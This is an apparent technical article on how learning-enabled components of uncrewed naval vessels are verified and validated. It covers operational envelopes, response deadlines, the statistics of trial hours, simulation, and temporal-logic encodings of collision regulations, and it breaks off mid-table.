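# Verification and Validation of AI in Naval and Other Time-Critical Autonomous Systems

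## What must be shown before a learning system may act on its own at sea?

Engineers verify and validate a machine before people rely on it. Verification checks whether a system meets its written requirements. Validation checks whether the system and its requirements suit the real task and setting. An autopilot that holds its ordered heading to within half a degree, as specified, would pass verification, but it should fail validation if it is unsuited to the narrow river where it will be used.

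Both disciplines are mature and have worked very well in aviation. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US expert committee report from the National Academies, puts the fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who took one flight every day would fly for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. Engineers achieved this largely with software whose behaviour people had specified in writing.

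Uncrewed vessels, collision-avoidance systems and automated defences increasingly contain learning-enabled components, which are parts whose behaviour comes from data. One example is a neural network that recognises ships. The network is a long formula with up to many millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training program tunes until the outputs match a set of examples. The British Ministry of Defence already operates surface and submersible platforms capable of autonomous operation, according to the Defence Maritime Regulator's *DSA03 DMR Guide to Regulation of Maritime Autonomous Systems*.

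### An example vessel

Suppose an uncrewed surface vessel is on passage along a busy coast while an operator ashore monitors it over a radio link. Cameras on the mast take several pictures a second. A neural network draws a box around each craft in a picture and attaches a label and a score. Tracking software combines the boxes from successive pictures with radar echoes to work out each craft's position, course and speed. A planner then computes a course and speed that keep the vessel clear of other craft and comply with the COLREGs, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. An autopilot moves the rudder and throttle. The vessel turns, the other craft respond, and the cameras record a changed scene.

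That full cycle of sensing, deciding, acting and the world's response is the closed loop. The harm an error does depends on where in the loop it falls. If the network misses a fishing boat in one picture at six miles, it can still detect the boat in the next. If glare hides the same boat for half a minute at close range, the planner holds its course because no boat appears in its input. Two detectors with the same percentage of correct pictures can differ greatly in how often they miss a boat for that long.

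A requirement for this detector might be to report at least 99 percent of craft longer than five metres, within two kilometres, in daylight. Verification would measure the percentage of these craft it reports. Validation would check whether the requirement suits the detector's intended use, for example whether this coast has kayaks too short to be covered and whether two kilometres is far enough away to first detect a fast boat.

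The phrase "in daylight" describes part of the detector's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which a particular automated function is meant to work safely. Car makers introduced the term. George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, said in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) that safety engineers restrict the domain to reach a given level of safety, while machine-learning researchers aim for a model that generalises across all environments.

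Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, pointed out that the ODD does not cover the responsibilities of the people in control of a ship, whereas most of the maritime industry expects people and automation to share the work. They proposed an operational envelope (OE), which defines the conditions and states in which the whole vessel can operate safely, including how tasks are divided between people and machines. It consists of a space of states, covering factors such as wind, traffic density, working sensors and engine condition, and a map that assigns each task, in each region of that space, to a person, to the automation or to both. The map must cover every state in the envelope, and the regions for any one task must not overlap, so that responsibility for each task is always clear.

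When fog comes down, the camera detector leaves its ODD, but the vessel may still be inside its OE if its radar works, it slows down and the operator watches more closely. The IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which the United Nations shipping agency adopted in 2026, classes this as a degraded state. This all depends on the vessel detecting the fog. The National Academies committee warned that if the fog detector is itself a neural network, it will make its own errors about whether the camera detector is fit to use.

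### Which parts learn

Developers use neural networks most often for perception. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes lightweight versions of YOLO, a widely used family of image detectors, that help uncrewed vessels detect small boats near the shore. The planning methods it covers are mostly conventional. One is the Dynamic Window Approach, which searches the speeds and turn rates that the vessel can reach within moments. Another uses finite state automata, which are explicit lists of situations and permitted transitions that several ships can synchronise.

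Planners can be conventional or learned. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) draws on literature that includes rule-based planners and model predictive control, in which a computer simulates candidate manoeuvres a short way ahead, carries out the start of the best one and then repeats the calculation. The literature also includes planners trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The National Academies committee judged that reinforcement learning can find highly effective controllers, but that relying on them may lead to unstable behaviour.

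A designer can also train one network to turn camera images directly into steering commands. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, call this the end-to-end approach. They found that the modular approach, which separates perception from planning, is more common in the autonomous vehicles that industry and government build. The example vessel is modular, so engineers can examine the list of tracks that passes from perception to planning.

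Underwater vehicles raise the same issues with worse sensors and more limited communications, so the network may have to classify objects on the seabed from sonar without being able to consult an operator. Ships' close-in defensive guns, such as the American Phalanx, in service since 1980, can search, track and fire automatically once the crew has enabled that mode, using conventional radar processing and written rules. They are relevant here because crews have long experience of supervising these machines, which act in seconds.

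Aircraft collision avoidance is relevant here because the problem is small and precisely defined. The ACAS X family of systems works out whether an aircraft should climb, descend or turn to avoid another, and its designers stored the answers in large lookup tables. Researchers later trained neural networks to compress the tables for ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, and those networks became a common subject of mathematical proofs. Papers on other problems still draw on that work, including *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), which concerns the certification of neural networks.

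### Why ordinary software assurance fits learned parts badly

Conventional assurance starts from a written requirement. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) gives the example that the weapon cannot fire while the turret is still rotating. "Fire" and "rotating" correspond to variables in the program, so an engineer can find the lines that enforce the rule, write tests for them and sometimes prove that no sequence of inputs breaks it. DO-178C, the software standard for civil aircraft, organises much of its evidence around tracing from requirement to code to test.

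Nobody can write the matching requirement for "looks like a boat". A colour picture of 1920 by 1080 pixels is about 6.2 million numbers, and no known condition on those numbers is true whenever a boat is present and false otherwise. The National Academies committee made the same point about a car in an image. It said the training examples take the place of the written specification, so the designers should at least state how much data they need and in what ways it must vary. For the example vessel, the data might need to vary in hull type, range, sea state, sun angle and rain on the lens. The specification would still have gaps, because no one can photograph every combination. Safety therefore depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples produces an output between their labels. Some learning algorithms have trouble satisfying this assumption.

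Code coverage is also much less useful for testing a neural network. In ordinary software, it measures the share of the program's statements or branches that the tests have run, so testers can see what remains untested. The program that runs a neural network consists mainly of loops that multiply, add and replace negative results with zero, and one photograph of an empty sea runs nearly all of it. A tester can therefore report nearly complete coverage before the network has processed an image of a boat. A good detector and a useless one may share every line of code and differ only in their weights, which code coverage does not measure. Haugh and colleagues wrote that in a trained system "there is no procedural logic to be traced".

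Much then depends on the data, which can be flawed in several ways. The National Academies committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. A boat detector could similarly learn to recognise the white wake instead of the hull, score well on photographs of moving boats and miss one that is drifting with its engine off. Labellers also make mistakes, such as omitting a box or placing it badly. Training tends to improve accuracy on common cases while increasing errors on rare ones. This can raise the score on a test set with the same proportions, but it causes problems when the vessel moves from a container port to a fishing ground, where the mix of cases is different. Simulated pictures can fill gaps where real ones are scarce or dangerous to collect, but they don't fully match conditions at sea.

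Designers build novelty detectors, which raise an alarm when an input is unlike anything in the training data, and the committee thinks every learned component should have one. But a network learns to represent only the features its training task needed. If a new kind of craft differs from the known ones in some feature that never varied in the training data, the network may represent it the same way as a familiar one, and the alarm will not sound. Engineers can hold back some known unusual inputs from training and measure how many the detector catches. This test assumes that those inputs resemble the unusual ones the vessel will meet, and in the committee's judgement nobody can test that assumption before deployment.

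Retraining weakens the evidence engineers have already gathered. When a programmer corrects a fault in ordinary code, colleagues can usually work out which functions the change affects and repeat the relevant tests. When an engineer adds a thousand pictures of kayaks and retrains the detector, every weight may change. The detector may now recognise kayaks but miss buoys it used to detect. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023), from the US Navy's air warfare centre at Lakehurst, discusses the severe form of this problem, catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses tasks it had learned before. Freezing the model is not a solution either, because the sea is an open world, and the National Academies committee regards a continuing cycle of spotting novelties, collecting data and retraining as a requirement for any system that works in one.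 The evidence must therefore be easy enough to produce that engineers can do so after each retraining.

The National Academies committee's comparison is only a rough guide to the size of the shortfall. It sets a best accuracy of 97.0 percent on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, against an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, a common baseline for safety-critical systems. Taken literally, this means the rest of the design would have to catch all but about one in thirty million of the network's mistakes. However, the accuracy figure comes from a 2019 paper in which a picture counts as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. The figure also gives errors per picture, while aviation engineers usually state 10⁻⁹ per hour of flight. The example vessel only needs to detect that something solid lies ahead, which doesn't require naming a thousand kinds of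 object, and a tracker that combines many pictures will compensate for isolated misses.

The conclusion still holds, because misses at sea are seldom isolated. The glare that spoils one picture also spoils the next hundred, so averaging over them helps very little. Thomas Dietterich, another member of the committee, told Frueh that machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average-case accuracy, whereas in safety-critical work the worst case matters.

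The committee, whose survey runs to the end of 2024, did not expect better networks alone to close the gap, so it looked to the design around them: radar or lidar for when the camera fails, components that report their uncertainty, and a vehicle that slows down and looks again when the uncertainty is high. The reported uncertainty must be calibrated. This means that if the software assigns a probability of 0.99 to a set of places where another craft may be a minute from now, the craft must turn up in that set 99 times in 100. For development, the committee favours a catalogue of scenarios, each with its own accuracy target and data, and a separate verification team that collects its own test data. For the example vessel, a crossing at dusk with a small unlit boat would get a stricter target than an empty sea at noon, however rare the crossing is. This is a sensible way to address the averaging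 problem, but it does not help with scenarios missing from the catalogue.

### How little time there is

In much of this work, meeting the deadline is as hard as achieving the required accuracy. When two craft approach each other head-on, the time to collision is the distance between them divided by the sum of their speeds.

| Encounter | Closing speed | Distance at detection | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
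| Two ships, 15 knots each | 30 knots (15 m/s) | 6 nautical miles | 12 minutes |
| Two fast craft, 40 knots each | 80 knots (41 m/s) | 2 km | about 49 seconds |
| Missile approaching a ship | 300 m/s | 25 km | about 83 seconds |

The missile's speed is more than seven times the closing speed of the two boats, but the ship has more time to respond because it detects the missile much farther away. The time available therefore depends on detection range as well as speed. If the example vessel's network first recognises the fast craft at one kilometre instead of two, about 24 seconds remain. A modest weakness in one component, measured in the laboratory as a few missed pictures of small distant boats, would thus halve the time available to the closed loop.

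Only part of the remaining time is available for deciding what to do. If the tracker needs five seconds of consistent pictures before it confirms a craft, and the vessel needs fifteen seconds to turn clear, 29 of the original 49 seconds are left for planning, any check on the plan and any human approval required. The missile's 83 seconds must likewise include the flight time of whatever the ship fires in response.

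Rødseth and colleagues turned the human part of this into a condition that designers can check. They define the maximum response time, T_MR, as the longest an operator will need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. The response deadline, T_DL, is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the process safe by itself. An operator may safely leave the controls only if the automation can calculate its deadline, raise the alarm that far ahead, and satisfy

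T_DL > T_MR.

When several functions run at once, the shortest deadline applies to the whole vessel. Suggested rough values for T_MR are one minute for someone who is awake but busy with another task and 20 minutes for someone asleep.

Comparing those values with the table shows whether an officer could take over if the automation cannot resolve the encounter and calls for help at the moment of detection. With 12 minutes available, a busy officer can take over but a sleeping one cannot. With 49 seconds, even the busy officer is too late. With 83 seconds, the busy officer would have 23 seconds left to decide and act. The one-minute and 20-minute figures are indicative, and a crew at its consoles will do better, but no plausible adjustment would let a person away from the screen respond in time to the fast craft.

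### Three demands on any method of checking

Engineers can gather evidence about such a vessel through trials, automated search in simulation, mathematical proof, monitors that run during operation, and tests of the people who supervise it. Results from any of these methods deserve much confidence only if the method can handle systems of realistic size, suits the stakes and the deadline, and relies only on human oversight that is workable.

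In topic N231-061 of its *23.1 Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) Proposal Submission Instructions*, the US Department of the Navy sought a toolbox for verifying neural networks and computer vision, both as individual components and inside closed-loop autonomous systems. It wanted the methods to be as automated and scalable as possible. The Navy took proposals until 8 March 2023, according to HigherGov's contracts database entry *Verification of Intelligent Autonomous Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence Components*.

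The call acknowledged significant advances over the preceding five years, then listed three difficulties that affect existing methods to different degrees. Some methods do not scale to naval problems of realistic size, some need an expert to tailor a new proof for every application, and others constrain the design too conservatively. For example, a rule that stops the vessel whenever another craft comes within five miles might be simple to verify, but on a busy coast the vessel would barely be able to move.

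The Office of Naval Research's *Science of Autonomy* programme addresses the same concern about size more generally. It seeks to learn how well results from analysis and simple laboratory experiments extend to the scale and complexity of naval operations. The concern is well founded for neural networks. The National Academies committee reported that formal methods, which prove a property for every case a model covers, do not scale to large, deep networks, so verification has to rely on testing.

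The Navy's call distinguishes safety-critical, mission-critical and time-critical uses, and gives an example of each. The safety-critical example is an uncrewed aircraft that uses computer vision to refuel from a hose behind a tanker, a few metres from other people. The mission-critical example is an undersea vehicle that searches the bottom with sonar and a camera. In the time-critical example, cheap, expendable vehicles must map a changing coastline without GPS within a set window. That window applies to the whole mission and is much less strict than 49 seconds, so a method may meet it and still be far too slow to avoid a collision. An analysis that takes a night to run may work well ashore but be useless on board.

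The evidence required also depends on how much risk society will tolerate. The National Academies committee treats risk as a function of the frequency and severity of harm, and calls a system safe when its risk falls below a tolerable level. That level depends on the setting. For example, the committee notes that the tolerable risk for an aircraft differs between commercial and military use. An expendable drone mapping an empty coast should need less evidence than a ferry-sized vessel in a strait, even if both carry the same detector.

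Funding since the call has been modest. Inknowvation's *Verification Tool for Intelligent Autonomous Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence Components* records one six-month award of $139,974 under the topic, to the company optoXense. Charles River Analytics, an American research firm, reports up to $2 million from the Office of Naval Research for TOOL-VAN, a toolbox meant to let non-specialists run verification algorithms on deep networks.

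The call contains little about oversight. The "user" in its text is the engineer who runs the toolbox, and the operator who watches the vessel does not appear. But the Office of Naval Research lists the division of roles between people and autonomous systems among its research problems, and the IMO's code includes human oversight and control among its stated objectives. Oversight belongs beside the other two demands because so much technical evidence relies on it. An engineer who accepts a detector that misses one boat in a hundred, on the grounds that the operator will notice the one it misses, is making a claim about the operator. Someone has to test that claim too, with a real person at the screen, in real time.

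## Why can trials at sea not supply all the evidence?

The most direct way to check the example vessel is to operate it at sea under supervision and count its serious failures. The waves, traffic and hardware are all real, so the results don't depend on the accuracy of a model. But the trial must last a long time before an absence of serious failures is good evidence that they are rare.

Suppose that serious failures occur at random, at an average rate of p per hour. The chance that a trial of n hours contains none is

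exp(−pn).

For a vessel that really does fail at rate p, this chance shrinks as the trial goes on. It reaches 5 percent when pn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the trial must last

n ≈ 3/p.

Engineers can then claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below p. This means that a vessel with a rate of p or higher would pass the test at most one time in 20. The probability that this particular vessel's rate is below p need not be 95 percent, because it also depends on how plausible such a low rate was before the test.

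Showing that a vessel has fewer than one serious failure per 100,000 hours requires about 300,000 hours of trials without a serious failure. That would take one vessel 34 years of continuous running, or ten vessels 3.4 years.

| Highest tolerable rate | Failure-free hours needed | One vessel | Ten vessels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 2 weeks |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 3.4 years |
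| 1 per 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 340 years |
| 1 per billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 34,000 years |

If one failure occurs during the trial, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the required time rises from 34 years to 54. Even a vessel ten times safer than the target has a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 300,000 hours.

### How far testing can reach

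*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published in 1993 by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examines this problem for a flight computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for one computer to fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 computers running at once.

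They also asked whether engineers could save time by extrapolating. As programmers fix the bugs they find, the failure rate falls, and a "reliability growth model" projects that decline forward. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six repairs. On that trend, the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

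*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same diminishing returns in the test records of a command-and-control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Programmers find and fix the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining bugs are harder to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less.

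Their best-known result is that an observer who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability, and watches it run for t hours without failure, should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify even odds on a thousand more. To expect a million more after that trial, the observer would essentially have had to expect that level of reliability beforehand.

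Kalra and Paddock applied the failure-free formula to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring such a death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

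These arguments are sound, but their strength depends on the target failure rate. A trial is practical for an expendable survey drone that may fail once in a thousand hours. The example vessel's target is stricter, and lies in the middle of the range that Butler and Finelli classed as "moderate reliability", between one failure per thousand hours and one per ten million. A hundred identical vessels could still complete the required 300,000 hours in about four months, so the number of hours makes a trial expensive but does not always rule it out. The assumptions behind the formula are a bigger problem.

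### What the arithmetic assumes

The formula assumes that the trial is a fair sample of later service. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain that, for trials of automatic braking in cars, failures must be independent of one another and their expected number must grow in proportion to the amount of driving. At sea, this means that the trial must resemble later use, what happens in one hour must not affect the next, and the software must stay the same.

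The resemblance matters a great deal when failures depend on rare weather. Suppose that fog is present for 2 percent of the trial and that the vessel fails 100 times as often in fog as in clear air. If its owners then move it, unchanged, to a coast with fog 20 percent of the time, its overall failure rate rises sevenfold. The long trial also provides little evidence about fog itself, because only 6,000 of its 300,000 hours are foggy. Those hours are enough to show only that the rate in fog is below one failure per 2,000 hours.

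*Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022), a US Naval Postgraduate School report, gives the example of a targeting system that engineers test on land in a temperate zone and sailors use in the tropics or near a desert. Dust clouds may be rare in the test but common in service. The report also notes that periscopes, which a naval surveillance system is meant to find, hardly ever appear in real recordings of the sea.

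The formula assumes that failures happen by chance, so it doesn't hold against an enemy who causes them deliberately. An opponent who learns that a certain decoy blinds the detector will use it at every opportunity, and the average failure rate from peacetime trials then has no bearing on the result. New equipment causes a similar problem even without deception, since a detector may fail to recognise a vehicle that did not exist when engineers collected its data. Trials in which colleagues play the enemy can expose such weaknesses, but they can't measure how often a real enemy will exploit them.

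Independence also fails for more ordinary reasons, such as when ten vessels in the same bay meet the same storm. Ten vessels at sea for 3.4 years log as many hours as one vessel at sea for 34 years, but they meet only three or four winters instead of 34. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier calculations in which even small departures from independence changed the conclusions significantly.

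Software updates also limit the evidence that trials can supply. Failure-free testing supports a claim only about the version tested, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). The safety engineer Philip Koopman made the same objection to the RAND calculation in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post to a mailing list for specialists. He wrote that each update, perhaps one a week, could invalidate earlier experience. With weekly updates, ten vessels would accumulate 1,680 hours on each version, which, without a failure, is enough to show a rate below one failure per 560 hours.

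Owners cannot stop updating the vessel's software either, because its networks need continual retraining. Some updates will also make the system worse. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a repair can introduce a new fault, which could be of any severity.

### Starting from earlier evidence

The failure-free formula leaves out what engineers knew about the vessel before it sailed. Bayesian statistics lets them include that knowledge as a "prior", a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, which they then revise using the trial results. But a complete prior contains far more detail than anyone can justify, and when a trial has no failures, those invented details can determine the answer.

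Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only a few beliefs, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the failure rate is no worse than the design goal". A theorem then identifies which of the priors that fit those beliefs gives the least favourable conclusion.

For a trial without failures, this worst case is simple. Let θ be the initial confidence that the vessel meets a design goal of ε failures per hour, and let p be the higher rate that the trial must rule out. The assessor places probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the remaining 1 − θ on a rate just above p, the unsafe rate that is hardest to distinguish from a safe one. Each good hour shifts belief towards ε. To reach a final confidence of c, the trial needs

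n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε) hours.

For the example vessel, take a design goal 100 times stricter than the tolerable rate of one failure per 100,000 hours.

| Initial confidence in the design goal | Failure-free hours for 95 percent confidence | One vessel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 519,000 | 59 years |
| 50 percent | 297,000 | 34 years |
| 90 percent | 75,000 | 8.6 years |
| 95 percent | none | none |

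In the car example, Zhao and colleagues found that strong earlier evidence, giving 90 percent initial confidence, cut the required testing from 275 million miles to 69 million. Weak evidence, giving only 10 percent confidence, raised it to 476 million. The saving is also easily lost. In another of their examples, a single death during testing raised the requirement to 3.9 billion miles, more than three times the figure from a standard Bayesian calculation with a flat prior.

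The method can also count evidence from before an update. After 69 million good miles with an old version, an assessor who is 99 percent sure that the new version is no worse needs 19 million more. An assessor who is only 80 percent sure needs 170 million, more than the old version needed.

The calculation therefore depends on where the 90 percent comes from. Littlewood and Strigini considered a developer whose method has worked every time so far. Starting from ignorance, after n successes in n projects, the expected chance of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90 percent would take eight earlier vessels, all similar to the new one and all known to meet the strict design goal. Demonstrating that for even one of them by trial alone would take 30 million hours. A more promising source, and the one Zhao and colleagues have in mind, is a simple safety subsystem without learned parts,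 which engineers can verify by conventional means. The calculation then depends on the quality of that subsystem and of the evidence for it.

### Counting near misses

Another way to shorten the trial is to count something more frequent than disasters. According to Kalra and Paddock, American drivers had 190 reported crashes and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet could therefore show that it matches their crash rate with about 1.6 million crash-free miles, while showing that it matches their death rate would take 275 million miles without a death.

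Counting near misses would take this further. Ships broadcast their position, course and speed through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and researchers use these records to study how closely ships pass one another. *Deciphering Spatial and Multi-scale Variations in the Effects of Key Factors* (2021) describes how some researchers define a near miss by the "ship domain", the area around a ship that its navigator wants to keep clear. If one near miss in 100 ends in a collision, a limit of one collision per 100,000 hours corresponds to one near miss per 1,000 hours. A single vessel could then complete the failure-free trial in four months instead of 34 years.

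But the ratio of one in 100 would come from ships with people on the bridge. An officer who notices a boat late will usually swerve, resulting in a near miss. If a detector never registers the boat, the planner will not turn to avoid it, and the same encounter may end in a collision unless the other skipper acts. If the true ratio for the uncrewed vessel were one in ten, the four-month trial would support a limit of only one collision per 10,000 hours. The trial is too short to produce the collisions engineers would need to measure the ratio directly.

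Car makers use a similar statistic, the number of "disengagements", in which a human driver takes over from the automation. Zhao and colleagues found its trend useful for planning tests but unsuitable for safety claims. A falling count may mean that the software has improved, or only that drivers have come to trust it more. Near misses are worth recording because each one gives engineers a specific event to investigate, but they can't be used to estimate collision risk without evidence about the ratio of near misses to collisions.

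### Running the hours in simulation

Simulation almost entirely removes the limit on test hours. A thousand computers, each running at ten times real speed, would complete 300,000 hours in 30 hours. Butler and Finelli doubted that faster testing could make it practical to test real-time software for long enough, partly because someone must judge whether each output is correct. Their doubt still has some force for their own reliability targets, because the same thousand computers would need 34 years to simulate three billion hours.

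Importance sampling, a statistical technique, can reduce the number of runs further. Engineers make dangerous encounters more common in the simulation, then correct the estimate for the added frequency. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a version for cars in which one nearby vehicle behaves more challengingly than usual while the rest drive naturally. If a hazardous crossing occurs once in 10,000 real encounters and once in ten simulated ones, each resulting collision counts as a thousandth of a collision. The estimate is unbiased as long as the figure of one in 10,000 is right. If the true figure is one in 1,000, the estimated risk from such crossings is ten times too low.

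Subset simulation, which *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) also covers, divides a rare event into more frequent steps. A one-in-a-million collision might consist of coming within 500 metres, then within 100 metres, then striking, each with a chance of one in 100 given the step before. Several thousand runs at each step can then replace many millions. Testers can push scenarios beyond what the vehicle could ever handle, for example by making a boat suddenly appear 20 metres ahead. The same paper warns that this gives highly erroneous results.

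All these savings assume that the vessel fails in simulation in the same ways as it does at sea. This assumption is easier to defend for a planner that receives a list of tracks than for a neural network that receives synthetic camera images of spray. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) found no rigorous way to convert a simulator's realism into a measure of risk. They also cited an old study of large IBM systems in which many faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Testers may find and fix many such faults in simulation and make the vessel hardly any safer.

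Betschinske and colleagues reviewed methods that might shorten road trials. Every method had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

### What trials are good at finding

The more often a fault occurs, the more likely a trial is to reveal it, so trials at sea are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. A fault that appears on average once every 100 hours has a 95 percent chance of appearing within 300 hours, which is less than two weeks at sea. Ordinary operation also reveals faults roughly in order of how often they will matter, which carefully chosen test scenarios may not do.

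Many of these faults lie outside any model. Salt dries on a lens, or the engine shakes the mast at a frequency nobody considered. A camera mounted two degrees out of line misplaces a boat two kilometres away by about 70 metres. If the radar's time stamps run half a second late, two fast craft closing at 41 metres per second are 20 metres nearer than the tracker calculates. Each component may pass its own tests, and the error appears only when engineers connect the components and take them to sea. Littlewood and Strigini made the related point that a mathematical proof applies to a description of a product and its surroundings, so it cannot reveal that the description is wrong.

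Trials also provide measurements that the other methods need, such as the range at which the detector first picks up a small boat in spray, or how local fishermen respond to a vessel with nobody aboard. The value of these measurements depends on careful records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) showed that logs which count failures without giving their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. For example, four logged detector errors could be four false alarms or four boats that the detector missed.

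## How is correct behaviour written so that a computer can check it?

A thousand computers simulating the example vessel would produce far more simulated sailing than people could watch, so a program has to identify which runs went wrong. Someone must first define "wrong" in terms of quantities the program can read, such as positions, speeds and times. A mathematical proof likewise needs an exact statement, and a monitor on board needs an exact condition for raising the alarm.

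Collisions are easy to define, because two hulls either touch or they don't. But a vessel that avoids a collision hasn't necessarily behaved correctly, since the other vessels may have swerved to avoid it. Other crews expect it to follow the COLREGs, and the IMO's MASS Code requires autonomous vessels to do so, according to *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026). Engineers have therefore tried to turn the COLREGs into formulas.

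Rule 15, the crossing rule, for example, applies when two power-driven vessels are on crossing courses that risk a collision. The vessel with the other on its starboard (right-hand) side, called the give-way vessel, must keep out of the way, and Rule 16 requires it to take "early and substantial action". The other, called the stand-on vessel, must hold its course and speed under Rule 17. It may manoeuvre once the give-way vessel is clearly failing to act, and it must manoeuvre once the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision on its own.

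### Temporal logic and the robustness value

A program can easily check whether a boat is on the starboard side at a given moment. The crossing rule also requires the turn to come after the encounter starts, and soon enough. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about order and timing. "Always" means that a condition holds at every moment, and "eventually" means that it holds at at least one moment. "Until" means that one condition holds up to the moment when another becomes true. Each can include a time bound, as in "eventually, within 60 seconds".

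Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, use signal temporal logic, a version for measured quantities. It gives each run a robustness value, a number for how far the run is from breaking the requirement, or how badly it breaks it. Suppose the requirement is that two vessels always stay at least 500 metres apart. The margin at each moment is the distance d(t) minus 500 metres, and "always" takes the smallest margin in the run:

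robustness = min over t of (d(t) − 500 m).

A run whose closest approach is 430 metres scores −70 metres, which is the amount by which it violates the requirement. A run whose closest approach is 510 metres scores +10 metres and passes narrowly. For "eventually", the program takes the largest margin instead of the smallest. For "and", it takes the lower of the two values, for "or" the higher, and for "not" it reverses the sign. "Until" combines the same minimums and maximums, so these steps are enough to score a formula of any length.

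The value distinguishes runs that pass narrowly from runs that pass comfortably, and programs that search for failures use it to find worse runs. But it depends only on the worst moment of a run, so a vessel that spends one second at 430 metres gets the same score as one that spends ten minutes there.

Another difficulty is that a formula may combine distances and angles, which have different units. Müller and colleagues convert both to seconds, dividing distances by the vessel's top speed and angles by its fastest rate of turn. For a ship with a top speed of 10 metres per second and a fastest turn of 0.03 radians per second, a 70-metre shortfall becomes 7 seconds, and a turn that is 10 degrees too small becomes about 6 seconds.

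### The crossing rule as a formula

Krasowski and Althoff (2021), in *Temporal logic formalization of marine traffic rules*, wrote the collision rules for two power-driven vessels in temporal logic. They believed they were the first to do this for the COLREGs, although Kreutzmann had already proposed a language for navigation rules based on a logic of space and time. Let C mean that a crossing encounter exists in which the vessel must give way, and let M mean that the vessel has turned at least 20 degrees to starboard. With times in seconds, the crossing rule is

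G[ (¬C ∧ G[10, 60] C) ⇒ (F[0, 120] M ∧ F[60, 180] ¬C) ].

G stands for "always", F for "eventually", ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", and ⇒ for "implies". The part before the arrow describes an encounter that is absent now, appears by the next recorded step ten seconds later, and lasts until the 60-second mark. The part after the arrow requires the vessel to complete its turn within 120 seconds of the start, and the encounter to be over at some point between 60 and 180 seconds.

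The first 60 seconds are the reaction time, which Krasowski and Althoff later explained as the time a human operator would need to decide whether the encounter will persist. For two ships crossing at right angles at 15 knots, this period starts when they are about 4,500 metres apart.

An "if, then" formula is also true whenever the "if" part never happens. A vessel that crosses an empty sea therefore satisfies the crossing rule, even if it has no collision-avoidance software. Müller and colleagues call this vacuous satisfaction. They score the condition and the duty separately, so a tester can discard runs in which the rule never applied.

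### Which rules, and how well ships obey them

The 2021 set has six rules and assumes open sea and good visibility.

| Rule | Subject | What the formula requires |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Safe distance | Never be on a collision course with 300 seconds or less to run |
| R2 | Safe speed | Keep between zero and 20 m/s |
| R3 | Crossing, giving way | Turn at least 20° to starboard in time |
| R4 | Head-on | Turn at least 20° to starboard in time |
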